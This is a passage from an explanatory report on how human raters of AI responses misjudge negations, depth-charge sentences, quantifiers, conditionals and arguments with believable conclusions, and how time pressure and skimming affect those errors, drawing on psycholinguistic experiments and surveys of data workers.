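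Amouyal and colleagues indicate that people did better on simpler, matched baseline sentences but give no percentage for them, so it is unclear how much of the 72% is due to the depth-charge wording. The baseline for the head injury sentence was "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", which gives the same bad advice with fewer negatives. Accuracy can be very low even on a baseline. For a different construction, they report 13.3% accuracy on the difficult sentences and 19.1% on the plain ones, using human results from an earlier study.

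The answer key is also a little strict. The head injury sentence literally means only that being trivial doesn't stop an injury from being ignored, so answering "yes" to "Can you ignore head injuries?" goes slightly beyond that meaning. The items also vary, since "No crime is too petty to be pardoned" has a fairly reasonable literal meaning and the head injury sentence does not.

### Plausibility and the popular reading

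Zhang and colleagues also asked 58 people on Mechanical Turk to rate sentences from 1 to 7 on whether they made sense and were well written. The sentences came in 32 sets, each with four versions.

| Version | Literal meaning | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored | Plausible | 5.70 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | Implausible | 4.54 |
| No head injury is too severe to be ignored | Implausible | 4.09 |
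| Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored | Implausible | 3.17 |

People rated the depth-charge version as more acceptable than the other two implausible versions but much less acceptable than the plausible one. Because a single rating covered both sense and style, a middling score could come from someone who read the sentence the usual way but disliked the phrasing.

To test whether common sense was responsible, the researchers asked another 31 people how far they agreed with the popular reading of each depth-charge sentence. Average agreement ranged from 3.09 for "Artificial ingredients should be abandoned, no matter how harmless they are" to 6.61 for the claim that head injuries should be treated, no matter how trivial. The more people agreed with the popular reading, the higher the first group had rated the depth-charge sentence. Agreement had no clear relationship with the ratings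 of the other three versions.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a "noisy-channel" account, in which readers allow for the possibility that the writer made a slip. Write $s_p$ for the sentence a reader sees and $s_i$ for a sentence the writer may have intended. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s_i \mid s_p) \propto P(s_i)\,P(s_p \mid s_i)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that someone would want to say $s_i$, and the second is the probability that $s_i$ comes out as $s_p$. The proposal here is that the speaker meant "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored" and mistakenly used "too" instead of "so … as".

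To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks people are 99 times as likely to want to say "never ignore a head injury" as "ignore them all". Someone with the first message in mind produces the depth-charge sentence 5% of the time, and someone with the second does so 95% of the time. The odds in favour of a slip are then $99 \times 0.05 / 0.95$, or about five to one, so the reader should be 84% confident in the popular reading. If the sensible message is only nine times as likely as the other, that confidence drops to 32%. Readers who reason like this make a reasonable inference about the writer's intention, even though they get the literal meaning wrong.

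Two further experiments support the account. People judged that speakers were more likely to say "too … to" when they meant "so … as to" than the reverse (5.24 against 4.52 on a seven-point scale). As those ratings would predict, readers were more likely to abandon the literal meaning of implausible sentences with "too … to" than of those with "so … as to". But the ratings measured people's intuitions about such slips, not how often they occur. One of the account's predictions also failed. Noisy-channel research has found that people consider omissions more likely than insertions, so readers should mentally restore a missing "not" more readily than they delete an extra one. The experiment with the added "not" found no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues concede that the role of negation is still unexplained.

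### Rival explanations

Readers may instead assemble a plausible message from "head injury", "trivial" and "ignored" without working out the sentence's structure. This is the "good-enough" or shallow-processing view. Both this view and the slip-correction explanation predict the popular reading, but a reader who consciously corrects a slip should notice that something is wrong with the sentence.

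*How do linguistic illusions arise?* (Paape, 2024) distinguishes consciously repairing a faulty sentence from reading it too shallowly to notice the fault. The 356 participants judged several kinds of faulty sentence, including depth-charge sentences such as "no test is too difficult to fail", and reported both whether they understood each one and whether it was correct. "I get it, but it's incorrect" suggests a conscious repair, while "I get it, and it's correct" suggests shallow reading. Paape concludes that the same person does both at different times, and sometimes sticks to the literal wording instead. Raters who noticed the fault could flag it if the task let them, but shallow readers wouldn't know there was a fault to flag.

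A third possibility is that readers cancel negatives in pairs. Paape, Vasishth and von der Malsburg proposed this in 2020, in work that Zhang and colleagues summarise. If "no" and "trivial" cancel, the sentence becomes roughly "At least one head injury is too dangerous to be ignored", which is sensible, so the reader accepts the original. This proposal does not explain why readers would not also cancel "too" and "ignored". Paape and colleagues also tested whether the negatives overload people's working memory. Participants with better working memory slowed down at the difficult words but were just as likely to fall for the illusion, so choosing more able raters may not help much.

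Hohaus and Bade argue in *When Maximality Is Not Maximally Informative* that readers are not making a mistake when they give "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" its popular reading. On their account, "too" compares something with a threshold, and the grammar allows two ways of setting it. The threshold for banning missiles is the smallest size at which a ban is possible, while the threshold for ignoring head injuries is the greatest severity at which we can ignore one. The head injury sentence then means that no head injury falls below the level that calls for treatment, which is the popular reading. They also point to "No wug is too dax to be zonged", where the made-up words remove the help of world knowledge and both readings seem equally available.

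If they are right, raters who take the popular reading have made no error, and a 90% "misreading" rate mostly reflects the answer key. But their analysis appears to predict that "Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored" could mean that some are minor enough to ignore. That claim is fairly reasonable, yet people rated this version lowest of the four. Zhang and colleagues raise the related objection that earlier proposals of this kind lack independent evidence for a second meaning of "too … to" in sentences without a negation. The literal reading therefore still looks like the better answer key, though a fair test of raters should not depend on such a disputed construction.

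### Confidence, rarity and the effect on labels

Readers do not seem to notice when they misread depth-charge sentences. In a 2016 experiment, Danish researchers asked people what such sentences meant and how certain they were. Sentences were harder to understand when they had more negations, an implausible combination of subject and verb (such as ignoring a head injury), or an illogical link between adjective and verb (such as triviality as a reason for not ignoring something). When a sentence had all of these features, participants misunderstood it and felt certain of their answers. A 1985 replication of Wason and Reich's work found that warning people about the anomaly helped somewhat, but many still misread the sentence.

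If the same holds for preference labelling, asking raters how confident they are will not reveal these errors, and a graded scale may record a misreading as a strong preference. Agreement between raters would be equally misleading, because most would make the same mistake.

Depth-charge sentences are probably very rare. Zhang and colleagues cite 8,828 instances of "too … to" in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains hundreds of millions of words, and only a fraction of those can also have "no" at the front and a negative verb at the end. No count of depth-charge sentences has been published, but anyone with a preference dataset could search it for "no … too … to" and read the results.

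Most of the errors found would do little damage. If an AI response contains the sentence "No symptom is too mild to be overlooked", the intended advice is almost certainly to take every symptom seriously, and both the rater and the user will understand it that way. A rater comparing it with "No symptom is too mild to be reported" may see no difference and choose on other grounds, which at worst fails to reward the better wording.

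Misreading is a greater danger when a complex sentence is meant literally and contradicts what people expect. If readers take multiple negatives to mean whatever seems more plausible, they may think a response that uses them to correct a popular misconception is endorsing it. Raters who share the misconception would then reward the response for a claim it does not make, and raters who know better would penalise a correct answer. This prediction is extrapolated from the effect of plausibility on depth-charge sentences, as no experiment here tested such corrections.

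## How often people misjudge quantified and conditional claims

People misjudge sentences like "Fewer than half of the patients had side effects" more often than matching sentences with "more than half", even though they contain no "not". The difference is four to nine percentage points, similar to the effect of adding a "not". People make errors far more often when they judge whether a conclusion follows from other claims. They may understand every sentence and still reason badly, so not all of the errors below are misreadings.

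### Amounts

Let $A$ be the patients and $B$ the people who had side effects. The two quantifiers then have these truth conditions:

$$\text{more than half: } |A \cap B| > \tfrac{1}{2}|A| \qquad \text{fewer than half: } |A \cap B| < \tfrac{1}{2}|A|$$

A reader who takes "fewer than half" for "more than half" will misjudge every case except exactly half, where both are false. "At least three" means three or more, and "at most three" means three or fewer, so "At most three patients had side effects" is true even if none did.

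*Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect* (Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and colleagues, 2020) compared "more than half" with "fewer than half" in two online experiments. In one, 72 native English speakers read a sentence about invented things, such as "Fewer than half of the glerbs are fizzda", at their own pace. They then saw the exact percentage and decided whether the sentence was true. They were right 97.7% of the time with "more than half" and 92.3% with "fewer than half". In the other experiment, 56 people checked sentences against a picture of 48 blue and orange dots as fast as they could. They were right 86.9% of the time with "more than half" and 81.8% with "fewer than half". Many of the errors with dots must come from misjudging the picture. The 7.7% error rate for "fewer than half" with exact percentages is closer to a pure misreading rate, because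 nobody had to estimate a proportion or know anything about the subject.

"Fewer than half" did more damage to true claims. On true sentences, it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points with percentages and 7.5 with dots, but on false sentences by only about 3 in each case. (The paper's text describes this pattern the other way round, but these are the figures it gives.)

The researchers also excluded 18 of 90 people from the percentage experiment and 40 of 96 from the dot experiment. One reason for exclusion in the percentage experiment was not answering "false" to "fewer than half" more often as the percentage rose. Anyone who consistently read "fewer" as "more" would have failed that test, so the published rate leaves out the people who misread the word most often.

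Deschamps, Agmon and colleagues (2015), in *The processing of polar quantifiers, and numerosity perception*, played sentences to people and then showed them blue and yellow circles. Accuracy was 88.3% for "many" and 83.9% for "few". In a separate group of 22 people, it was 90.5% for "more than" and 81.9% for "less than". The difference was about the same whether one colour clearly outnumbered the other or the numbers were close. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the sentences with the symbols < and >, so the difficulty seems to come from the words rather than from comparing quantities.

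Some disagreement about "few" is not error. *Most quantifiers have many meanings* points out that "more than half" has a clear threshold, while "many" and "few" do not. People may also change their own thresholds over time. In *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, individuals' thresholds at different times had a correlation of 0.92 for "most" but only 0.55 for "many". If an answer key marks "Few patients had side effects" as true or false when 20% of them did, it uses a cut-off that isn't part of the meaning of "few".

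There is little evidence on "at least" and "at most". *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* found that negative wording clearly produced worse results than affirmative wording for "at least". For "at most", it found no clear difference in objective performance, although readers' own ratings of difficulty tended to differ. Deschamps and colleagues mention a 2010 study by Geurts and others that included both phrases, but its analysis compared them with "more than" and "fewer than", not with each other. There is no good error rate for "at most", and using the one for "fewer than half" would be a guess.

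### Why "fewer" is harder than "more"

"Many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work" implies that many ride a bike to work. With "few", the inference runs the other way: if few ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy one. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A quantifier $Q$ is upward monotone if

$$Q(A, B) \text{ and } B \subseteq B' \;\Rightarrow\; Q(A, B')$$

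and downward monotone if the same holds with $B \supseteq B'$. "More than half", "many" and "at least three" are upward monotone. "Fewer than half", "few" and "at most three" are downward monotone, which means that they reverse the usual direction of inference. A reader who overlooks the reversal may go from "Few patients had serious side effects" to "Few patients had side effects", which could easily be false.

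In 1971, Just and Carpenter found that people verified sentences with "many" faster than sentences with "few" when they looked at 2 dots of one colour and 14 of another. They proposed that people mentally store "few" with a hidden negation, roughly as "not many", and need an extra step to process it. A sentence can also contain more than one reversal. "Few of the patients took fewer than two tablets" contains two, which cancel out for the word "tablets". In 2005, Geurts and van der Slik studied inferences from sentences with two quantifiers to see how such combinations affect difficulty.

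Researchers still disagree about the cause. Deschamps and colleagues consider whether "few" and "less" are harder because they are rarer words, because they need an extra grammatical operation, because they serve a different purpose in conversation, or because reversed inference is itself hard. They doubt that rarity matters, partly because participants responded to a picture shown about two and a half seconds after the quantifier. In *Measuring the Cognitive Cost of Downward Monotonicity by Controlling for Negative Polarity*, Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky (2019) tried to separate the effect of reversed inference from the effect of "few" being the negative member of a pair. "Small" is also the negative member of its pair, but it doesn't reverse inferences.

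*Empty-Set Effects in Quantifier Interpretation* offers a different explanation, based on an asymmetry between things that fit a description and things that don't. For example, "Fewer than five of the dots are blue" is true if no dot is blue, but a reader who looks for blue dots finds nothing to support it.

Schlotterbeck and colleagues tried to tell an extra step apart from a general reluctance to use "fewer than half" as a description. They used a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "true" or "false". If the evidence starts midway between them,

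$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-av}}$$

where $a$ is the distance between the boundaries and $v$ is the speed at which evidence builds up. Time spent on anything else, such as reversing an answer, makes the response later but does not appear in the formula. The researchers found both effects. "Fewer than half" added 34 milliseconds of this other time with percentages and 43 with dots, out of total delays of 184 and 258 milliseconds. It also slowed the build-up of evidence, and in this model that is what produces the additional errors. But the model has no place for a forgotten reversal, so it can't show that people never forget one.

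### "Some" and "no"

"Some elephants are mammals" is true in logic, where "some" means "at least one":

$$\exists x\,(\text{Elephant}(x) \wedge \text{Mammal}(x))$$

Many people call a sentence with "some" false when "all" would also be true, even though the sentence is logically true. *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures* (Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott, 2026) reports three untimed experiments in which people rejected such sentences on 42%, 41% and 34% of trials. Several earlier experiments found rates of around 60%.

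The usual explanation is that listeners expect speakers to be as informative as they can. If someone asks "Did you meet all of my friends?" and you answer "Some of them", they will conclude that you didn't meet them all, because you would have said so if you had. Linguists call this added "not all" a scalar implicature. A reader who includes it takes "Some elephants are mammals" to mean "Some but not all elephants are mammals", which is false.

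Bull-Morales and colleagues asked participants what each sentence meant after they had judged it true or false. After answering "false", participants chose "some but not all" 74% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. After answering "true", they most often chose "at least some", though only about half the time. Kissine and De Brabanter had argued in 2023 that people reject these "some" sentences without having "not all" in mind, since most of their participants who answered "false" did not choose that meaning afterwards. Bull-Morales and colleagues reanalyzed the data from one of those studies and found that people chose "some but not all" 35% of the time after "false", against 4% after "true". Answering "false" is therefore linked to the "not all" reading, but some people probably reject the sentence simply because it sounds odd.

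People who reject "Some elephants are mammals" are probably not being careless. In *Some utterances are underinformative* (Bott and Noveck, 2004), participants who rejected such sentences took longer than those who accepted them, and rejections became more common when people had more time. "Some" can mean "some and possibly all" or "some but not all". Both readings are ordinary English, so an answer key should accept either answer where the readings conflict and mark errors only where they agree.

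| Facts | "At least some" reading | "Not all" reading | Answer key | Errors in the three experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All X are Y | True | False | Accept either | Not applicable |
| Some X are Y and some are not | True | True | True | 6–10% |
| No X is Y | False | False | False | 3–6% |

If every field on a form is required and a response says "Some of the fields are required", a rater who marks it down has given a good preference label, whether "some" means "at least one" or "some but not all", because the response may lead a user to leave fields blank. The answer key for an audit of misreading therefore differs here from the standard for a good response.

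In the same experiments, participants wrongly rejected true sentences such as "No trout are mammals" on 22%, 26% and 23% of trials, although they had no time limit and had practised with feedback. They rejected true sentences with "all" on only 7% to 9% of trials. Ignorance of biology can't explain the difference, because they correctly rejected sentences such as "Some trout are mammals" at least 94% of the time. They wrongly accepted false sentences with "no", such as "No elephants are mammals", on only 7% or 8% of trials. An auditor should therefore test true claims with "no" separately, since raters may be especially likely to reject correct statements such as "No antibiotics work against viruses".

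### Arguments with believable conclusions

AI responses often give reasons for a conclusion, and raters may have to judge those reasons. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, even though a true conclusion doesn't make an argument valid. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

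Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested whether people's beliefs affect their judgments of logical validity. One argument had the premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive". These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. Most people accept a different conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because they know it is true. It does not follow from the premises, since every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette.

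The table gives the percentage of participants who accepted each kind of argument. A perfect reasoner would accept all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

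In the first experiment, the researchers asked people to take their time and be sure of the answer, so haste does not explain the errors. In the third, they twice stressed that "yes" was correct only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Most participants read the premises inside a short article of about 80 words, which is closer to an AI response than a bare sentence is. A group that saw only the premises performed no differently. Most participants made this error, so a majority vote would not correct it, as with depth-charge sentences.

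Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Alternatively, people may not fully grasp that a conclusion has to follow necessarily, and think it enough that the premises don't contradict it. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants to test whether people reason better about conclusions they doubt, as the table seems to show. It found that believability does not generally change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though this varied with individual ability. On that evidence, a believable conclusion mainly makes people readier to say "valid", whatever the argument.

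More recent error rates are lower but still high. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, gave eight arguments to 239 Argentinian undergraduates. Those who worked alone averaged 1.22 correct answers on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, an error rate of 39%. Groups of three to five who had to agree on an answer averaged 0.99, an error rate of about 50%. Discussion helped with valid arguments, including those with unbelievable conclusions. If the same holds for raters, asking them to settle disagreements by discussion could entrench errors on invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

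How much this matters for preference labels depends on what the developer wants to reward. A rater who prefers a response because its conclusion is true may give the right label even if the argument is bad. But the label may be wrong if the developer asked raters to judge the reasoning, or if both responses reach the same conclusion and only one gives a sound argument for it.

### Conditionals with negated parts

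People can draw four inferences from a conditional such as "If the tenant is late with the rent, the landlord may charge a fee," but two of them are invalid.

| Inference | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The tenant is late, so the landlord may charge a fee | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The landlord may not charge a fee, so the tenant is not late | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The landlord may charge a fee, so the tenant is late | No |
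| Denying the antecedent | The tenant is not late, so the landlord may not charge a fee | No |

According to *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025), people accept modus ponens most often, then modus tollens, and the two invalid inferences less often and about equally. This order is consistent for abstract material, but results for realistic material vary with what people know about it. For example, someone may accept that the sum of two numbers is not even because the numbers are not both even, until they think of 3 and 5, whose sum is 8.

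Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning*, pooled experiments that recorded each person's full set of answers. Across 39 experiments with 2,378 participants, about 42% accepted all four inferences, and only 12% to 21%, depending on the type of task, accepted just the two valid ones. All four are valid when "if" means "if and only if", so many of those who accepted all four may have read it that way. As with "some", an answer key should not count that reading as an error unless the context rules it out, for instance by listing other reasons for charging a fee.

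Negation inside the conditional changes these rates, but it doesn't always increase errors. Oaksford, Chater and Larkin report that 70% of participants denied the antecedent when the conclusion was negative, as in "so the landlord may *not* charge a fee". The figure fell to 46% when the conclusion was affirmative, as in "If the tenant is late, the deposit is not refundable. The tenant is not late, so the deposit is refundable."

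A likely reason is that people have to deny "not refundable" and then cancel the two negations to reach "refundable". Some don't complete these steps, and so avoid an invalid inference by accident. The same difficulty can make them miss a valid one. "If the tenant has not paid, the landlord may charge a fee" and "The landlord may not charge a fee" together imply that the tenant has paid. This inference is modus tollens, and people are less willing to draw it when its conclusion is affirmative. Evans, Clibbens and Rood (1995), in *Bias in Conditional Inference*, found this preference for negative conclusions mainly in modus tollens and denying the antecedent. *The processing of negations in conditional reasoning* (2001), a meta-analysis, found it in affirming the consequent as well. Careful thought may not remove the preference, since *Intelligence and negation biases on the Conditional Inference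 Task* attributes it at least partly to slow, effortful reasoning.

A denial can even lead people to the opposite of the valid conclusion. In *Modus Tollens, Modus Shmollens*, participants learned that if a soup tastes of garlic, it contains garlic. They also learned that Carole had told Didier there was no garlic in their soup. If Carole is right, the soup doesn't taste of garlic. Most participants concluded that it does, presumably because she would have had little reason to mention garlic otherwise. Raters could make a similar inference when a response denies something that nobody had suggested, but this extrapolates from conversations between people.

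### Claim types ranked by expected error

The table ranks claim types by raw error rate and includes single negations and depth-charge sentences for comparison. The ranges come from different tasks, so small differences in rank mean little, and applying any of them to preference labels is an extrapolation. The column for easier counterparts shows how often people misjudge similar claims that lack the difficult feature.

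Ranking these wordings by response time instead of errors would give a different order. Deschamps and colleagues found that people responded faster to sentences with "more than" and "less than" than to those with "many" and "few", yet misjudged "less than" slightly more often than "few". "All but", as in "All but two of the drugs are safe", ranks last because slower reading is weaker evidence of misjudgment than errors are. In the requirements study, people took longer to read "all but" than the matching negative wording and found it harder, but did not make clearly more errors.

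| Rank | Claim type | Errors (%) | Easier counterpart (%) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depth-charge sentence with an implausible literal meaning | 65–90 | No clean figure | Accuracy |
| 2 | Invalid argument, believable conclusion | 39–92 | 6–13 (unbelievable conclusion) | Accuracy |
| 3 | Conditional taken to support denying the antecedent | 46–70 | No clean figure | Acceptance rates, which include "if and only if" readings |
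| 4 | Valid argument, unbelievable conclusion | 38–54 | 8–16 (believable conclusion) | Accuracy |
| 5 | True claim with "no" | 22–26 | 7–9 (true claim with "all") | Accuracy |
| 6 | Ordinary double negative | About 19 | 12 (one negation) | Calculated, not measured |
| 7 | "Fewer than half", "few", "less than" | 8–18 | 2–13 ("more than half", "many", "more than") | Accuracy |
| 7 | Single "not" | 12–16 | 4–13 (affirmative) | Accuracy |
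| 9 | "All but" | No rate | No rate | Reading time only |

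## What time pressure and skimming do to these errors

In most of the experiments so far, judging the claim was the whole task, so people had a reason to read every word. But raters often work to a target time and skip parts of the responses. Haste probably makes misreading more common, but it does not bias judgments of every kind of claim in the same direction, and slower raters are not necessarily more accurate.

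### How much time raters have

Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers employed by 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. According to their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those workers felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

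The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. The respondents included search quality raters and content writers as well as people who compare AI responses. Still, some interviewees described conditions that would make careful reading hard. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task that ran over its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

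Time targets may also affect which raters label which responses. More than 60% of workers reported at least occasionally skipping or escalating tasks because the estimated time is too short. If they mostly skip long and convoluted responses, those responses end up with the raters who are most willing to rush.

Two reports show how much the work varies. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026), one person's account of one employer, describes timed tasks, including reviews of AI output, that the software reassigned if a worker ran over time. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a more deliberate procedure in which OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses.

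Pay varies just as widely. In October 2025, the news agency AFP reported on a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents per task on five labelling platforms. To make $15 an hour, she would have to finish a task every 12 seconds at the lowest rate and every minute at the highest. The vendor GlobalLogic at first paid "super raters" of Google's AI products $28 to $32 an hour and later hires $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. On 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform's advertised rate for a typical kind of work open to US residents was 4.35 times the worst-paying one's, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs.

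Five minutes is plenty of time to compare two short responses, but it can be too little for longer ones. At a third of a second per word, which is about the pace in the reading study described below, a rater can read 900 words in five minutes. Two responses of 450 words each would leave no time to read the prompt, reread a confusing sentence or look up a fact.

### Deadlines and different kinds of claim

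People who answer slowly may need the time to work out a sentence, or they may simply be waiting until they feel sure. Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, separated the two by controlling when people answered. Participants read a sentence and had to respond as soon as they heard a signal, which came after anything from a very short delay to several seconds. The researchers described the growth of accuracy with the curve

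$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $d'$ measures how well people tell true sentences from false ones, where 0 means they are guessing. Accuracy first rises above chance at time $\delta$, then increases at a rate set by $\beta$ toward $\lambda$, its limit when people have plenty of time.

The curve shows when extra time would help raters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that affirmative and negated claims both have a ceiling of 3.5, which means 4% errors if people have no leaning towards "true" or "false". Accuracy rises at $\beta = 2$ per second for both, but starts rising after half a second for affirmative claims and after a full second for negated ones. People who must answer at 1.5 seconds then misjudge 6.5% of the affirmative claims and 13% of the negated ones. At four seconds, both rates are about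 4%. If the negated claims had a ceiling of 2.35 instead, people would misjudge at least 12% of them however long they took.

In earlier experiments, people often rejected true claims containing "no" and accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even without time pressure. Relaxing the time targets is therefore unlikely to remove those errors.

People in a hurry seem more likely to read "some" literally, as "some and possibly all". Bott and colleagues trained one group of participants to use that reading and another to read "some" as "some but not all". The second reading took longer to compute, and a difference in final accuracy could not explain the delay. In *Some utterances are underinformative*, participants were also slower, and less accurate, when instructed to use "some but not all", and they chose that reading less often when they had less time. However, Bott and colleagues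 mention a 2004 study in English that found no such delay, and a 2010 eye-tracking study in which the delay disappeared after changes to the wording and the other test items.

A hurried rater may read "Some of the fields are required" literally and accept it as true when all of them are required. This more literal reading can produce a worse label, because the sentence implies that some fields are optional.

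People rely more on what they already believe when they judge arguments in a hurry. In *Rapid responding increases belief bias* (2005), Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes gave people ten seconds to judge each argument. These people were more influenced by whether the conclusion was believable, and gave fewer logically correct answers, than people who worked under the standard conditions. A hurried rater may therefore read a quantifier more literally but pay less attention to the logic of the argument that contains it.

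None of the experiments covered here varied the time limit for negated sentences, so any estimate of how often time pressure makes people miss a "not" is an extrapolation. The two-step procedure gives a reason to expect more errors, because people may run out of time before they reverse the answer. If haste made them miss one reversal in five, instead of the one in eleven or twelve estimated earlier, their error rate would rise from 12% to 22%.

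These laboratory deadlines last seconds, though, and a rater with five minutes can spend several seconds on any one sentence. Time pressure is more likely to affect raters by making them skim.

### What raters leave unread

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced PreferRead, a dataset that records how people read when they compare AI responses. Three people judged each of 1,000 response pairs, which came from preference data that Anthropic had collected for a 2022 paper. The 300 participants were native English speakers from Prolific, and each received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The screen blurred all the text, and participants revealed words by moving the mouse over them. The researchers asked them to read carefully and let them reread freely.

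A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words in total. Participants paused the mouse for at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. They may still have read the rest, since readers spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the". But "not" is also short and common, so mouse movements alone can't show whether someone noticed it.

Participants skipped the most words near the ends of responses, especially rejected ones. On average, they skipped about 22 words in a rejected response and 16 in a chosen one. (These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping, because 55% coverage would leave about 60 words unread in each.) De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. This is efficient when the opening is enough to judge the response, but a rater who has already decided may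 never see a decisive warning or exception in the last line.

Participants reread at least one part in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they chose in 38% of trials, but to the one they rejected in only 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% finished with their chosen response, apparently to confirm the decision. Raters who reject a good response because they overlooked a "not" are therefore unlikely to go back and find it. Participants also reread no more often when the two responses were similar in meaning, so these data give no sign that raters look more closely at pairs like the two ibuprofen answers, which differ by a single prefix and need closer reading than most.

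Skipping a sentence and misreading it affect the label differently. A rater who skips a negated sentence forms no opinion about its claim, while one who skims past only the "not", or reads it and loses track of it, believes the opposite of what the response states. Suppose the better response in a pair depends on one negated sentence, 20% of raters never reach it, and 12% of the others misread it. About 10% of all raters then get the claim backwards and choose the wrong response. If the 20% who didn't read it split evenly between the responses, another 10% of labels will be wrong. Clearer wording would help only the raters who misread the sentence.

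PreferRead can't supply the real values for this calculation because it has no answer key. It does measure agreement between raters, which was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.25. With two options chosen about equally often, that means two raters picked the same response roughly 62% of the time. Much of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

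De Langis and colleagues found that raters who agreed and raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the words (58% and 57%), and they conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But raters can agree because they misread a claim in the same way, so this comparison is a poor test of whether skimming causes misreadings. The mouse tracking may also have changed how people read. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, while others felt revealing a little text at a time helped them focus.

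### Experiments in which time limits did no harm

A time limit improved people's judgements in one series of experiments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers whether news documents were relevant to a search topic. The results were best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives the details. The table shows how well majority votes of US workers matched an earlier set of reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement). All three conditions used the same documents.

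| Time per document | Kappa |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 |

The "exactly 30 seconds" rule hid the document after 30 seconds and also kept workers from answering sooner. With no limit, half of them took 13 seconds or less, so the rule made many people spend longer than they would have chosen to. The improvement may come from preventing haste. A plain maximum of 30 seconds made little difference to kappa, but very short limits lowered it. In a separate experiment with other documents, kappa was 0.52 with a 15-second limit and 0.39 with a three-second one.

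Judging what a text is about also takes less careful reading than checking its claims. A worker can tell that an article is about carbon monoxide poisoning by glancing at a few words, and overlooking a "not" will rarely change the answer. Results were worst on the two most technical topics, one of which was carbon monoxide poisoning, and Maddalena cautions that time limits may suit general topics better than technical ones. These experiments are good evidence that raters don't need unlimited time to judge a text's topic, but they provide little evidence about how long raters need to notice a double negative in a dosage warning.

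### Response time as a signal of label quality

In PreferRead, raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, a difference of about six seconds over two responses of average length. If haste were the main cause of bad labels, the raters who agreed should have been the slower ones. Raters who disagreed were also more likely to go back and forth between the responses, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as indecision, but rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed.

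Difficult pairs take longer and also cause more disagreement, so slow labels can be worse on average even if slowing down helps every rater. These results therefore don't mean that reading slowly makes people worse at the task, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

| | Hurried rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | 60 seconds, 8% errors | 80 seconds, 5% errors |
| Pair with a double negative | 100 seconds, 30% errors | 120 seconds, 22% errors |

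The careful rater makes fewer errors on both kinds of pair. But when the labels are sorted by time alone, the error rate averages 6.5% for those that took less than 90 seconds and 26% for those that took longer. A developer who discarded the slow labels would lose nearly everything the careful rater had contributed on double negatives. It would be fairer to compare different raters on the same pair and allow for each person's usual speed.

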